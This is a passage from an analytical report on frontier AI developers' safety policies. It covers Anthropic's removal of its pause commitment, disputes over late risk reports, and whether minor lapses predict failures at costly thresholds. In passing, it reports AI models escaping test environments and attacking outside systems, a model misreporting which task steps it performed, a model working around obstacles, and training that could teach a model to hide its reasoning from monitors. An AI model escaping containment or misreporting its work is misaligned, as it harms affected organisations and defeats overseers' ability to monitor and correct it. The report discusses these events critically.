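It is less clear that one company's exceptions encourage other companies to make them. Nolan and Kahn note that earlier in 2025 OpenAI released its research tool Deep Research weeks before publishing the system card, and that critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 short and vague. Google may have taken OpenAI's delay as a sign that nobody would mind, or all three companies may have been in a hurry. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute blamed competitive pressure, which would have produced the same pattern even if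 no company's exceptions had influenced another's.

### Anthropic's version 3.0

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it formally revised a major commitment. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic still called its core promise on catastrophic harm "a public commitment", and most readers took the promise to mean that the company would pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 removed the commitment and turned the measures that Anthropic considers necessary to keep risks low across the industry into recommendations, which the company says it can't promise to follow alone.

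Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it promises to hold back its own until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments and it can't yet match them.

The old commitment always had exceptions. According to GovAI, a footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception considerably, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to press the US government for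 regulation.

Karnofsky explains the change by describing Anthropic's preparations for its next thresholds, which the company's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing within two years. People generally understood the policy to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers at that point. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the company's work so much that the effect would be similar.

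If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, it would therefore have had to stop or slow down. Karnofsky thought this would badly damage the company with little public benefit, because the evidence of danger would probably be too uncertain to persuade governments or competitors to act. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities" and to judge the company's safeguards adequate. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements, but he felt the pressure and wanted to remove it.

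Gallagher reports a simpler reason from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, who told TIME magazine that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

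This is very close to Kydland and Prescott's problem. Anthropic made a promise when the threshold was far away and found it unattractive to keep as the threshold approached. Anthropic could reply that circumstances had changed, since it had hoped in 2023 that governments would act by the time models became this capable. But Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says the lack of regulation was not a recent discovery and the revision was mainly meant to correct design flaws. He had been pushing for the change since February 2025, and Anthropic issued version 2.2 that May with the "public commitment" still in it. He had not yet persuaded the company, but the promise was already less secure than the outsiders relying on it knew.

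### The critics' reply

In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the online forum LessWrong, one critic said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold Anthropic to it. Another participant defended the old policy because its text clearly stated when Anthropic would pause, even though the company could later change the text. The critic answered that a pause really depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea, because otherwise they would rewrite the policy. In his view, a company hasn't committed to anything "if you can simply change the commitment any time".

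A second critic accepted that a new policy would need revision, but had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the link between dangerous capabilities and a pause. This critic thought Anthropic had broken a meaningful promise that people had based career decisions on. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz also treats the change as abandoning earlier commitments, and points out that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made them.

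Karnofsky replied in the same discussion that he suspected the complaint about promises had at least some truth to it, but that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. He had always expected a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically. In his original post, he also denied that Anthropic could revise the policy at will, since this revision took him about a year of effort. He wanted people to ask whether a change is good, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad in itself.

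Judging each revision on its merits is a sensible way to assess a policy's content, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint about credibility. It requires outsiders to assess the risk themselves, and a commitment was supposed to help them when they couldn't. A year of internal argument is a real obstacle to changing a policy, but outsiders can't see how hard it was, and the obstacle may be smaller next time.

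The pressure Karnofsky describes also has more than one possible remedy. A company with a strong motive to find its models safe can remove the consequence that creates the motive, as Anthropic did, or it can let someone unaffected by that consequence judge whether the models are safe. Anthropic didn't do the latter at the lower levels, although it requires outside review of heavily redacted reports on its most capable models. GovAI thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as board approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level.

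Anthropic nevertheless handled the revision much better than Google handled its missing card. It gave detailed reasons and changed the text before reaching the thresholds at which the old commitment would have required a pause. Anthropic says it could have complied easily by defining the higher safety levels loosely, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit. GovAI agreed with most of Anthropic's reasoning but reported that some people had lost trust in the company's commitments. A company can therefore follow the correct procedure for a revision and still lose more credibility than it would by publishing a document late.

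### Whether small steps would have predicted the large one

Anthropic kept small promises right up to the revision. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 on February 10, 2026, although it had concluded that the model did not cross the threshold at which the policy required such an analysis. Version 3.0 of the policy took effect two weeks later, and someone who judged the company by its recent punctuality would have had no warning of the change.

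The three-day delay of 2024 would not have helped either, because it was unrelated to the competitive pressure that later led the company to drop the pause. This is roughly what Kreps and Wilson's model predicts, since publishing a report is worthwhile for any company that wants people's trust, whether or not it would pause when pausing became expensive.

People who did predict the change based their predictions on incentives. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who argued in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, said after the revision that he had never given the policy any credence. In the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*,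 a commenter reasonably asked where he had said so beforehand.

Anthropic's earlier revisions were also more informative than its punctuality. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one, saying that the commitment added needless complexity. That May, the month it first activated ASL-3, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, saying that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. A careful reader could have noticed that Anthropic tended to relax requirements as they came due. The pattern was not perfect, since the March revision also added a new weapons threshold, and it is easier to see now than it was then.

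This case is consistent with a modest form of the strict view, that keeping small steps is necessary for trust but not sufficient. Few of the view's supporters would claim that a company that publishes every report on time will also give up a large amount of money when its rules require it. Some small steps also help outsiders hold a company's leaders to account. Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online and logs the changes, so outsiders could see exactly what it had removed in February 2026.

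### What makes an exception credible

A company that can't complete a step on time can still give outsiders a good reason to trust it, if it handles the exception well. Five features help:

- **Advance notice.** The company announces the exception before the deadline. It then has to defend its choice without knowing how things will turn out, so it can't rely on a harmless outcome.
- **A named approver.** One person or body accepts responsibility, preferably someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch. Anthropic's policy requires explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous.
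- **Reasons.** They should be specific enough to show which later cases would not qualify. "The laboratory lost its samples" excuses one late test, while "we needed more flexibility" could excuse any number of them.
- **A new date.** Without one, outsiders can never say that the company has missed the step.
- **Outside review.** Someone independent checks that the reasons are true and that the company did what it said it would do instead.

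The cases in this dispute had these features to very different degrees.

| | Anthropic's late tests, 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro's card, 2025 | Anthropic's version 3.0, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | No | No | Before the thresholds, but on the day it took effect |
| Named approver | No | No | The board, under the policy's rules for changes |
| Reasons | Yes | None for the delay | Yes, at length |
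| New date | Not needed, as the tests were complete | Only "forthcoming" | None, as the commitment ended |
| Outside review | None announced | Google did not say | Private feedback on drafts |

A good notice of a delay can be short. Suppose a company is due to finish testing whether its new model can help someone make biological weapons by June 30. On June 20, it announces that the test will finish on July 12 because a contractor's laboratory has closed for repairs. It says that the head of safety approved the delay, and it asks an outside evaluator to confirm the reason. Until the results arrive, it will offer the model only to a small group of trusted testers. The test is still late, but the company has limited the added risk, and the public can check whether it meets the new date.

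## Whether lapses at one release predict lapses at costly thresholds

A costly threshold is a point at which following a company's framework means delay, lost revenue or withholding a model. Developers rarely face that choice in public, so outsiders look for clues in how they carry out smaller duties. But a company can fully explain a twelve-day delay and still leave outsiders unsure what it will do at a costly threshold. In April 2026, a dispute over whether Anthropic had published an analysis of its newest model a few weeks late led to an argument about how useful such clues are.

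### The timing of Anthropic's Mythos analysis

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model at the time, on February 24, 2026. According to the model's system card, early signs of its abilities worried the company so much that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours reviewing a model's alignment before allowing widespread internal use. Over the following weeks, it gave access to partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft so they could look for weaknesses in important software. On April 7, Anthropic announced the model but did not release it to the general public. It said more than 40 other organisations had access, and it published an analysis of misalignment risk, the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026).

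Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24. When Anthropic publicly deployed a model it considered significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report, the policy required it to publish a discussion of how the new model changed that report. The policy required the same discussion within 30 days of Anthropic determining that a model in internal use posed "significant risks above and beyond" those of its public models. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that Anthropic probably broke the rule on public deployment and may have broken the 30-day rule.

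The policy did not define public deployment, and people in the discussion considered three readings.

| What counts as public deployment | When the duty began | Whether the April 7 analysis was on time |
|---|---|---|
| Any use outside Anthropic | When the partners got access, weeks before April 7 | No |
| The wider access announced on April 7, but not the partners' earlier use | April 7 | Yes |
| Use by members of the general public | It had not begun | Yes, since nothing was due |

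The critic who wrote the post thought any use outside the company should count, because the partners run so much of the world's software that a misaligned model could do more damage there than almost anywhere else. The critic also saw no principled reason to count the 40 later organisations and leave out the partners. One commenter thought it more natural to ask whether an ordinary member of the public could use the model. A reply pointed out that, on that reading, the policy did not cover releasing a model to a limited group of outsiders.

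Anthropic's system card says the duty applies "if we release a model", which suggests that the company thought it applied on April 7. The commenter suspected that someone had copied the passage from an earlier card, or written it when Anthropic still planned a general release. This is plausible because the card is inconsistent. One passage explains why Anthropic decided to release the model to a few partners, but a footnote a few pages later says the model "has not been released".

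Another commenter rejected this defence, arguing that Anthropic had a habit of implying a commitment and then, when people complained, pointing to the literal wording of its promise. They thought a company that doesn't want people to hold it to the broader promise should write a clearer one.

The 30-day rule is harder to apply. Anthropic published on April 7, 42 days after staff began using the model. If it had determined on the first day of use that the model was risky enough to trigger the rule, its deadline would have been March 25 by the critic's count, and it would have published 13 days late. But the 30 days ran from the determination, and the policy set no deadline for making one. If Anthropic made it on March 9 or later, it published on time. Anthropic may also never have made one. It described the risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and nobody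 outside the company can say whether that is a significant increase. The critic asked an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, and its answer was that the case for a breach was strong, but the critic thought the question was closer.

joanv, in *joanv's Shortform*, asked why the new policy had taken effect on the very day that staff got the model. A commenter added that Anthropic had published its first Risk Report that day too, and asked whether it should have covered Mythos. Another replied that a company trying to keep the model out of the report would more sensibly have waited until February 25. That is a good reason to doubt a deliberate evasion, though it doesn't explain the coincidence.

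Anthropic revised its rules on these publications in May, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still doesn't define public deployment or specify when the company must decide whether an internal model is risky enough to report. The same argument could therefore happen again.

The public probably lost little from the delay. Anthropic left dangers from outside use out of the April analysis because the model was not generally available. If it had published the same document when the partners got access, readers would have learned about the model's tendency to work around obstacles, but not about the risk on the partners' systems.

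The critic said that the details of the episode barely mattered to catastrophic risk and that arguing over them was mostly "nitpicking", but also that getting easy things right is "in fact predictive of getting the hard stuff right". Both claims can be true, because a harmless lapse can still be evidence about the company. Anthropic had weeks to decide whether its partners' use counted as public. Some people hope to make advanced AI safe by having AI systems do most of the research while a few humans supervise. Those supervisors would have to make much harder decisions under at least as much time pressure.

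Anthropic came close to accepting the second claim. In the April analysis, it disclosed errors in how it had trained, monitored, evaluated and secured the model. It did not think the errors were very dangerous in a model with its level of capability, but said they reflected a standard of rigour that "would be insufficient for more capable future models".

### Disorganisation and unwillingness to pay

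A small lapse can predict a large one for two reasons. The company may be disorganised, so it loses track of deadlines, misreads its own rules or fails to notice that a safeguard has stopped working. Or its managers may know what a safety rule requires but decide that something else matters more.

These weaknesses cause failures at different points. A disorganised company may test a model so badly that it never learns the model has crossed a capability threshold, so nobody has to decide whether to pause, whereas an unwilling company learns this and releases the model anyway. If one developer recognises 80 per cent of its dangerous models and holds back 90 per cent of those it recognises, it stops 72 per cent of all its dangerous models. A better-organised developer that recognises 98 per cent, but holds back only a fifth of those it recognises, stops about 20 per cent.

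Outsiders can sometimes tell whether a company's lapses come from disorganisation or unwillingness. A disorganised company makes mistakes in both directions, so it will sometimes test too early or apply a safeguard it didn't need. If all of a company's mistakes save it time or money, unwillingness is the more likely explanation. It also helps to know what managers did when somebody pointed out the problem. Disorganisation is easier to fix than unwillingness, for instance with a better calendar and a person responsible for each deadline, so the lapses it causes soon go out of date as evidence.

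The Mythos delay looks more like disorganisation, because the analysis itself would not have been hard to publish a few weeks earlier. But a commercial motive is possible, since publishing it in March would have told competitors about a model that Anthropic had not yet announced. The critic mainly blamed an inability to create and follow a checklist, while the commenter who complained of Anthropic's habit of retreating came closer to accusing it of unwillingness.

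### An example with two types of developer

An invented example shows how much a small lapse could reveal about a developer's willingness to follow demanding safety steps. Suppose half of all developers are committed to their frameworks and half are unwilling to make large sacrifices for them. Committed developers follow 95 per cent of easy steps and 90 per cent of demanding ones. Unwilling developers follow 80 per cent of easy steps but only 20 per cent of demanding ones.

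If there were 1,000 committed developers and 1,000 unwilling ones, 900 of the committed and 200 of the unwilling would follow their frameworks at a costly threshold. Someone who knows nothing about a developer's past should therefore put its chance of doing so at 55 per cent (1,100 in 2,000).

Suppose each developer first faces one easy step, and 50 committed developers and 200 unwilling ones miss it. Of those 250, 85 (34 per cent) would later complete a costly step, 45 of them committed and 40 unwilling. Of the other 1,750, who complete the easy step, 1,015 (58 per cent) would later complete a costly one.

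Missing an easy step therefore lowers the chance by 21 percentage points, while completing one raises it by only 3, because most developers of both types complete easy steps. Outsiders can learn more from longer records, as the table shows for the same two types.

| What outsiders have seen | Chance that the developer keeps the next costly step |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% |
| One cheap step kept | 58% |
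| One cheap step missed | 34% |
| Ten cheap steps kept | 79% |
| Nine cheap steps kept and one missed | 58% |
| One costly step kept | 77% |
| One costly step missed | 28% |

A developer that has missed one step in ten looks slightly better than one with no record, which supports forgiving an occasional late document. Completing one costly step is about as strong evidence as completing nine that cost little, so a developer that has once withheld a profitable model has given better evidence than one that has only published several reports on time.

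The calculation treats each step as independent once the developer's type is known. But the same few employees may publish all ten reports, and one good project manager could account for the entire record.

The example also depends heavily on the gap between 95 and 80 per cent. If unwilling developers also kept cheap steps 95 per cent of the time, the chance would stay at 55 per cent whether or not a step was missed. An unwilling company has a good reason to be that careful, since Kreps and Wilson's model implies that it gains from looking committed until keeping its word becomes too expensive. If concern for appearances led such companies to keep 98 per cent of cheap steps, a missed one would actually raise the chance to 70 per cent.

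Outsiders therefore learn most from small steps that already require some sacrifice from the company. A developer unwilling to make larger sacrifices later may still publish a flattering safety report on time, but it is less likely to publish an embarrassing one or to postpone a launch by two weeks so that its testers can finish.

### What developers have done when safety was expensive

The best-known cases pair a smaller lapse or warning with a later decision in which safety had a real cost.

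| Developer | Earlier lapse or warning | Later costly decision | Did the earlier event point the right way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Late and incomplete evaluations, 2024 | Applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | No |
| Anthropic | Disputed timing of the Mythos analysis, spring 2026 | Postponed work on its next model, November 2026 | No |
| OpenAI | Squeezed testing of GPT-4o, 2024 | Kept to its testing schedule despite employees' warnings, 2026 | Yes |
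| OpenAI | Those warnings and the incident that followed in July 2026 | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No |
| xAI | Framework six months late, August 2025 | Released a model above its own limit on lying, a week later | Yes |

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, but being unable to rule this out was enough to require the safeguards. They involved extra security work and filters that sometimes inconvenience customers. Anyone who had taken the three-day delay of 2024 as a sign that Anthropic was unwilling to follow its safety procedures would have predicted this decision wrongly.

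Two facts count against the favourable reading. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard the same month, so it was meeting a somewhat easier version of its promise. The eleven-month gap in its biological-weapons filters, which The Next Web reported, also began that May. Anthropic was willing to pay for the filters but did not notice that they were off on its contractors' platforms, so a company can evidently be willing to pay for safety measures and still be too disorganised to apply them fully.

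Anthropic's conduct in 2026 fits the same description. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring the company was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains its models, faster than it could check them. Some runs had accidentally trained a model on its own written reasoning, which Anthropic tries to avoid because it could teach the model to hide what it is thinking. In April the company froze all changes to these environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems and restored those only after fixing them. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms.

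In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur, 2026) reports that the company moved the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, at least six weeks later. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes a delay to a model's release and to its use by employees. The articles may differ because Amodei's essay mentions several delays. He wrote that Anthropic had also paused the general release of some new models until it could improve its filters against misuse.

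According to Mathur, Amodei said that no safety incident, or credible fear of one, had prompted the decision. He considered six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. This is good evidence that the company will accept a short delay. It is weaker evidence that the company would accept a pause lasting years, and Johnson understood Amodei to mean that Anthropic would not hold back while competitors passed it.

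Anthropic was not always following a rule when it held back. Its system card for Mythos Preview states that its policy did not require it to withhold the model from general release. Amodei likewise presented the November delay as a higher standard Anthropic had chosen for itself. These decisions are evidence of the company's priorities, but they do not show whether it would obey a rule its leaders had come to think mistaken.

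In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had emailed senior executives to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, and the company added no security measures. The New York Times saw the messages and reported the warning and the company's response in an article that DT Next carried in 2026.

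An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the newspaper that the company took safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but acknowledged that it needed to improve its security faster. The employees spoke anonymously, and the Times disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. But the newspaper had seen the emails, so its report does not rely only on the employees' memories.

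This case differs from a late report because the employees had identified the weakness that mattered. Poor monitoring during tests could directly make an escape harder to notice and stop, as well as being a sign that OpenAI might be careless elsewhere. Executives knew of the concern and put the schedule first, which suggests unwillingness more than disorganisation. The case does not show how often such warnings are followed by no harm, because employees of a large company raise many concerns and reporters have most reason to look for the ones that preceded a disaster.

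In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The Times attributed this to security concerns raised by researchers at the company. Mother Jones cites a different explanation that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave to The Wall Street Journal. She said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which steps of a task it had carried out. Both reasons could be true. In either case, OpenAI gave up a launch it had wanted, a few months after executives had refused to slow down its testing.

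OpenAI may have learned from the July incident, or withholding a model may have become less risky for the company than releasing one. By then it was reportedly investigating tens of thousands of possible security incidents, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from developing new products without outside approval of its safety standards. A launch that went wrong would have harmed the company far more than in the spring.

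The pattern critics expect is clearest at xAI. According to Gallagher, the company had promised a framework by February 2025 but published a draft made up largely of placeholders, and the fuller version came six months late. A week after that, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, the coding model it considered exempt from the new framework's limit on lying. xAI therefore missed a fairly easy duty and then a harder one, which would have meant giving up a product.

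xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 per cent, just under the limit of 50. This may mean that xAI had begun to take the limit seriously, or that it had adjusted the model until it passed. The score alone cannot distinguish the two.

The table omits Google because there is no clear case at a costly threshold to compare with its late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and its handling of Deep Think. For example, Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro tested below all its capability thresholds, so Google did not have to choose between safety and a launch under its framework.

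### David Robinson's case for culture over rules

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, thinks culture is the most important difference between careful and careless companies. He had worked there for three and a half years, led the drafting of its current safety framework, and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an essay that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws".

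He wants AI companies to operate like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with careful planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. As far as he knew, none of his colleagues at OpenAI had experience keeping aeroplanes or nuclear reactors safe. He also wants new science, because nobody yet knows how to make sure a more capable model will behave safely when people aren't watching it.

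If Robinson is right, a company's small and large lapses have a common cause, and a missed step is a symptom of it. But a good publication record can make a company look more careful than it is. OpenAI published a safety report with each major launch while Robinson was in charge of writing them, and he still concluded that the company was not nearly careful enough.

Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, said Robinson's main criticism was correct. He thought that practices adequate for the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed with Robinson but stressed that the problem was not confined to one company. He regretted helping to popularise "iterative deployment", releasing models step by step to learn from experience, because companies had used it as an excuse to be sloppy.

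Mowshowitz accepts that rules are useless without a culture that respects their purpose, since people determined to get around a rule will find a way. But he also wants rules and laws, and thinks even the culture Robinson describes would not be enough for systems much smarter than people. He says Anthropic has worked hard on its culture, but reports that many people there seem to believe they will muddle through because they are more competent than their rivals.

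Outsiders also can't see a company's culture, which seriously limits its use as a guide for them. Every company can claim to have a good culture, and the employees best placed to contradict that claim may lose their jobs for doing so. Robinson's proposal would also do more about disorganisation than about unwillingness. An expert from the airline industry might have noticed the monitoring problem that the two OpenAI employees noticed, but executives would still have had to accept a delay.

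### Why the record gives no firm estimate

In three of the five cases in the table of developers, a lapse or warning came before a costly decision in favour of safety. People chose these cases because they were memorable, so they are not a random sample. Even if they were, the usual 95 per cent interval for the true rate would run from 15 to 95 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference in the invented example, between 58 and 34 per cent, a researcher would need about 67 costly decisions by developers that had kept an easy step and another 67 by developers that had missed one.

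People also disagree about what to count. If Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in version 3.0 counts as a failure at a costly threshold, the tally becomes three out of six. If "public deployment" meant use by the general public, the Mythos delay was not a lapse and its row should be removed.

Some developers disclose far more of their lapses than others. Mowshowitz was pleasantly surprised that Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report revealed faults the company could have kept to itself, provided that it was not leaving out the worst, but the public learned of the warnings at OpenAI from leaked emails. A developer that commits ten lapses and discloses eight will look four times as careless as one that commits twenty and discloses two, even though it committed half as many.

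Even Anthropic's disclosures have awkward gaps. After the company's models attacked real systems, the Office of Rep. Casar complained in a letter about the incidents that Anthropic had not fully answered whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of the danger. If someone did, the table is unfair to OpenAI. Anthropic's board receives a quarterly report on possible breaches that staff have raised, but under the policy the company decides whether to tell the public, even about a confirmed breach with a material safety risk. The best data on small lapses are therefore inside the companies.

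Circumstances changed too much between the cases to compare them simply. When xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in 2025, few people outside the field were paying attention. By the time Anthropic announced its delay in November 2026, several companies had admitted that their models had escaped from tests, and AI had been a major issue in the American midterm elections. A developer might behave differently in those conditions even if its commitment to safety hadn't changed.

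### Evidence from trucks, airlines and refineries

Some industries have enough cases to measure whether minor failures predict serious ones. In *Predicting Truck Crash Involvement* (2005), Murray, Lantz and Keppler analysed the records of 540,750 American truck drivers over three years. Drivers with a violation for an improper turn were 105 per cent more likely to have a future crash, and those with a violation for reckless driving were 325 per cent more likely.

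These are relative increases. If 2 per cent of drivers would otherwise crash, a 105 per cent increase raises that to about 4 per cent, so most drivers with the violation still won't crash. The link between the violation and a crash is also unusually direct, because a driver who turns badly may crash during another bad turn. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a developer that monitors its tests poorly, rather than one that publishes a report late.

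Airlines provide a contrary example. *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Barnett and Wang, 2000) found that American airlines with more minor incidents and non-fatal accidents tended to have a slightly lower risk of passenger death. This is poor evidence that minor incidents make flying safer, because fatal crashes are so rare that one or two can decide an airline's ranking. Some airlines may also report more incidents because they look harder for them. But the finding is still a reason not to rank AI developers by the number of lapses they admit to.

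Inspectors record only the violations they find, so a nuclear plant can have a clean record because it follows the rules or because its inspector missed violations. Jonathan Feinstein's *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989) addresses this problem with a statistical model that separately estimates how often plants break rules and how often inspectors notice. Nobody could yet do this well for AI developers, because the method requires many inspections by different people using similar standards.

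Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) bears more on willingness to pay for safety. She studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that lower profits went with higher accident rates, especially among the smaller ones. Bad management could cause both, but the correlation still suggests that outsiders should watch a developer's finances as well as whether it completes safety procedures on time, because a company that kept its promises when it had plenty of money may find them harder to afford later.

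Good results on one kind of safety can hide failure in another. In March 2005, a tower at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled with fuel, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people. A panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker investigated safety at BP's American refineries and reported in 2007. BP had emphasized personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls and vehicle collisions, and its injury rates had improved. The panel found that BP had mistakenly taken this as a sign that its process safety was acceptable too. Process safety means preventing leaks, fires and explosions, and it depends on different work, such as maintaining equipment and investigating alarms.

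Punctual safety reports could mislead people about how well an AI developer contains its models during tests, since different staff usually handle the two jobs. Even within security, meeting targets in some areas did not mean that Anthropic had covered the others. In spring 2026 it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old work. Most teams had met them by early summer. In July, the company discovered that its models had broken into real systems during tests run by outside partners, an area that the whole effort had missed.

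## What a harmless outcome changes in law and in blame

People arguing about whether a harmless outcome excuses a missed safety step often treat four questions as one: whether the company broke its rule, how much blame it deserves, what penalty fits, and what it must now repair or report. Suppose a company tests a model three days late and the model turns out to be safe. The safe result doesn't change the fact that the company missed its deadline, but few people would want to fine it $1 million. Someone who calls the delay trivial and someone who calls it a violation may therefore agree that the company broke its rule and that it shouldn't be fined.

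### Moral luck

People who agree that a company broke its rule can still disagree about how much to blame it. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel examined this kind of disagreement in two 1976 papers, both called *Moral Luck*. Moral luck occurs when someone deserves more or less blame because of something outside their control.

Nagel describes a lorry driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. A child runs into the road, the driver can't stop in time, and the child dies. If no child had appeared, the driver would have blamed himself only slightly for the same neglect.

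Nagel saw this as a conflict between two beliefs that are hard to give up. People seem to deserve blame only for what they control, and the driver had no control over where the child was. Yet almost everyone blames a driver who kills a child far more than one who gets home safely. Anyone who keeps the first belief has to blame the two drivers equally, either by condemning everyone who puts off a brake check as harshly as the driver who killed, or by going easier on that driver. As a compromise, the philosopher Michael Zimmerman proposed that both drivers are equally blameworthy, but that one is also responsible for a death.

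Developers who skip a test are in the same position as the driver. If two companies skip the same test for biological weapons and only one of their models helps a poisoner, both have broken their frameworks. People will disagree about whether the luckier company deserves less blame, and more facts about the models may not settle the disagreement. Experiments on outcome bias give some reason to distrust the feeling that the luckier company deserves less.

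The driver may have been lucky because his brakes were sound all along, or because they were faulty but the road was empty. Similarly, an untested model may have been too weak to help a poisoner, or it may have been dangerous but never misused. A company whose model was too weak put nobody in danger, which is a reason to care less about the episode, but its managers didn't know that when they skipped the test. If the driver had a mechanic's report from the previous month saying his brakes were sound, however, he would deserve less blame because of something he knew when he set out. The low-risk defence also relies on what people knew at the time, so even those who reject moral luck can accept it.

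In Williams's example, a driver kills a child through no fault of his own. Williams thought the driver would still feel a different kind of regret from a bystander's and might want to make amends. A person can therefore have something to repair without being at fault. A company that skips a test and harms no one is in the opposite position, since it is at fault but has no victim to compensate.

### How the law separates penalties from compensation

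In England and Wales, dangerous driving is a crime even if it harms no one, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. If the same driving causes a death, the maximum is life.

David Lewis, in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), compared sentencing that depends on whether harm results to a lottery. Two people who take the same risk face the same chance of a heavy punishment, and Lewis thought this might make the system fair. The argument is harder to apply to AI developers, because a company that caused a catastrophe might be unable to pay for the damage.

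Compensation depends much more directly on harm. In an ordinary negligence case, the person suing has to prove an injury as well as carelessness. The US Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit agency, had misleadingly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses, while the alerts on the other 6,332 stayed in its files. The court assumed that TransUnion had not taken reasonable care over any of the 8,185 people's files, but ruled that only the 1,853 could sue for damages over this in federal court.

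### Harmless error

Under the harmless-error rule, an American appeal court lets a verdict stand despite a mistake at trial if the mistake did not affect the result enough to matter. For instance, the court may uphold a verdict even though the judge wrongly admitted a witness's statement, if five other witnesses gave the same evidence. "Harmless" here refers to the effect on the verdict, so the rule resembles the no-difference defence more than the no-harm defence.

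Whether a court treats a mistake as harmless depends heavily on which side has the burden of proof. In *Chapman v. California* (1967), a prosecutor had improperly commented on the defendants' decision not to testify. The Supreme Court required the state to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the comments had not contributed to the verdict. In *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), the government had failed to give veterans a required notice about their benefit claims. There, by contrast, the Court normally expected the veterans to show that the failure had hurt them.

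Courts do not apply the harmless-error rule to every mistake. If a judge wrongly denies a defendant the lawyer of their choice, an appeal court will overturn the conviction without asking whether that lawyer would have won. The Supreme Court explained in *United States v. Gonzalez-Lopez* (2006) that nobody can know how a different lawyer would have conducted the case.

### Sierra Club v. Marsh

In *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), a federal appeals court considered a planned cargo terminal on Sears Island, Maine. Federal law requires agencies to study the environmental effects of a major project before approving it. The Sierra Club asked a lower court to halt the work, arguing that the agencies' study was inadequate. That court refused, partly because it did not think a breach of the procedure was enough to show irreparable harm.

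The appeals court told the lower court to reconsider. Judge Stephen Breyer, who later joined the Supreme Court, explained that the injury was the added risk to the environment when officials decide without a proper analysis. The injury therefore begins when they make the uninformed decision, even if the project later does little damage. Breyer also warned that an agency finds it harder to change course once it has committed to a project, so a later study may not have the same effect.

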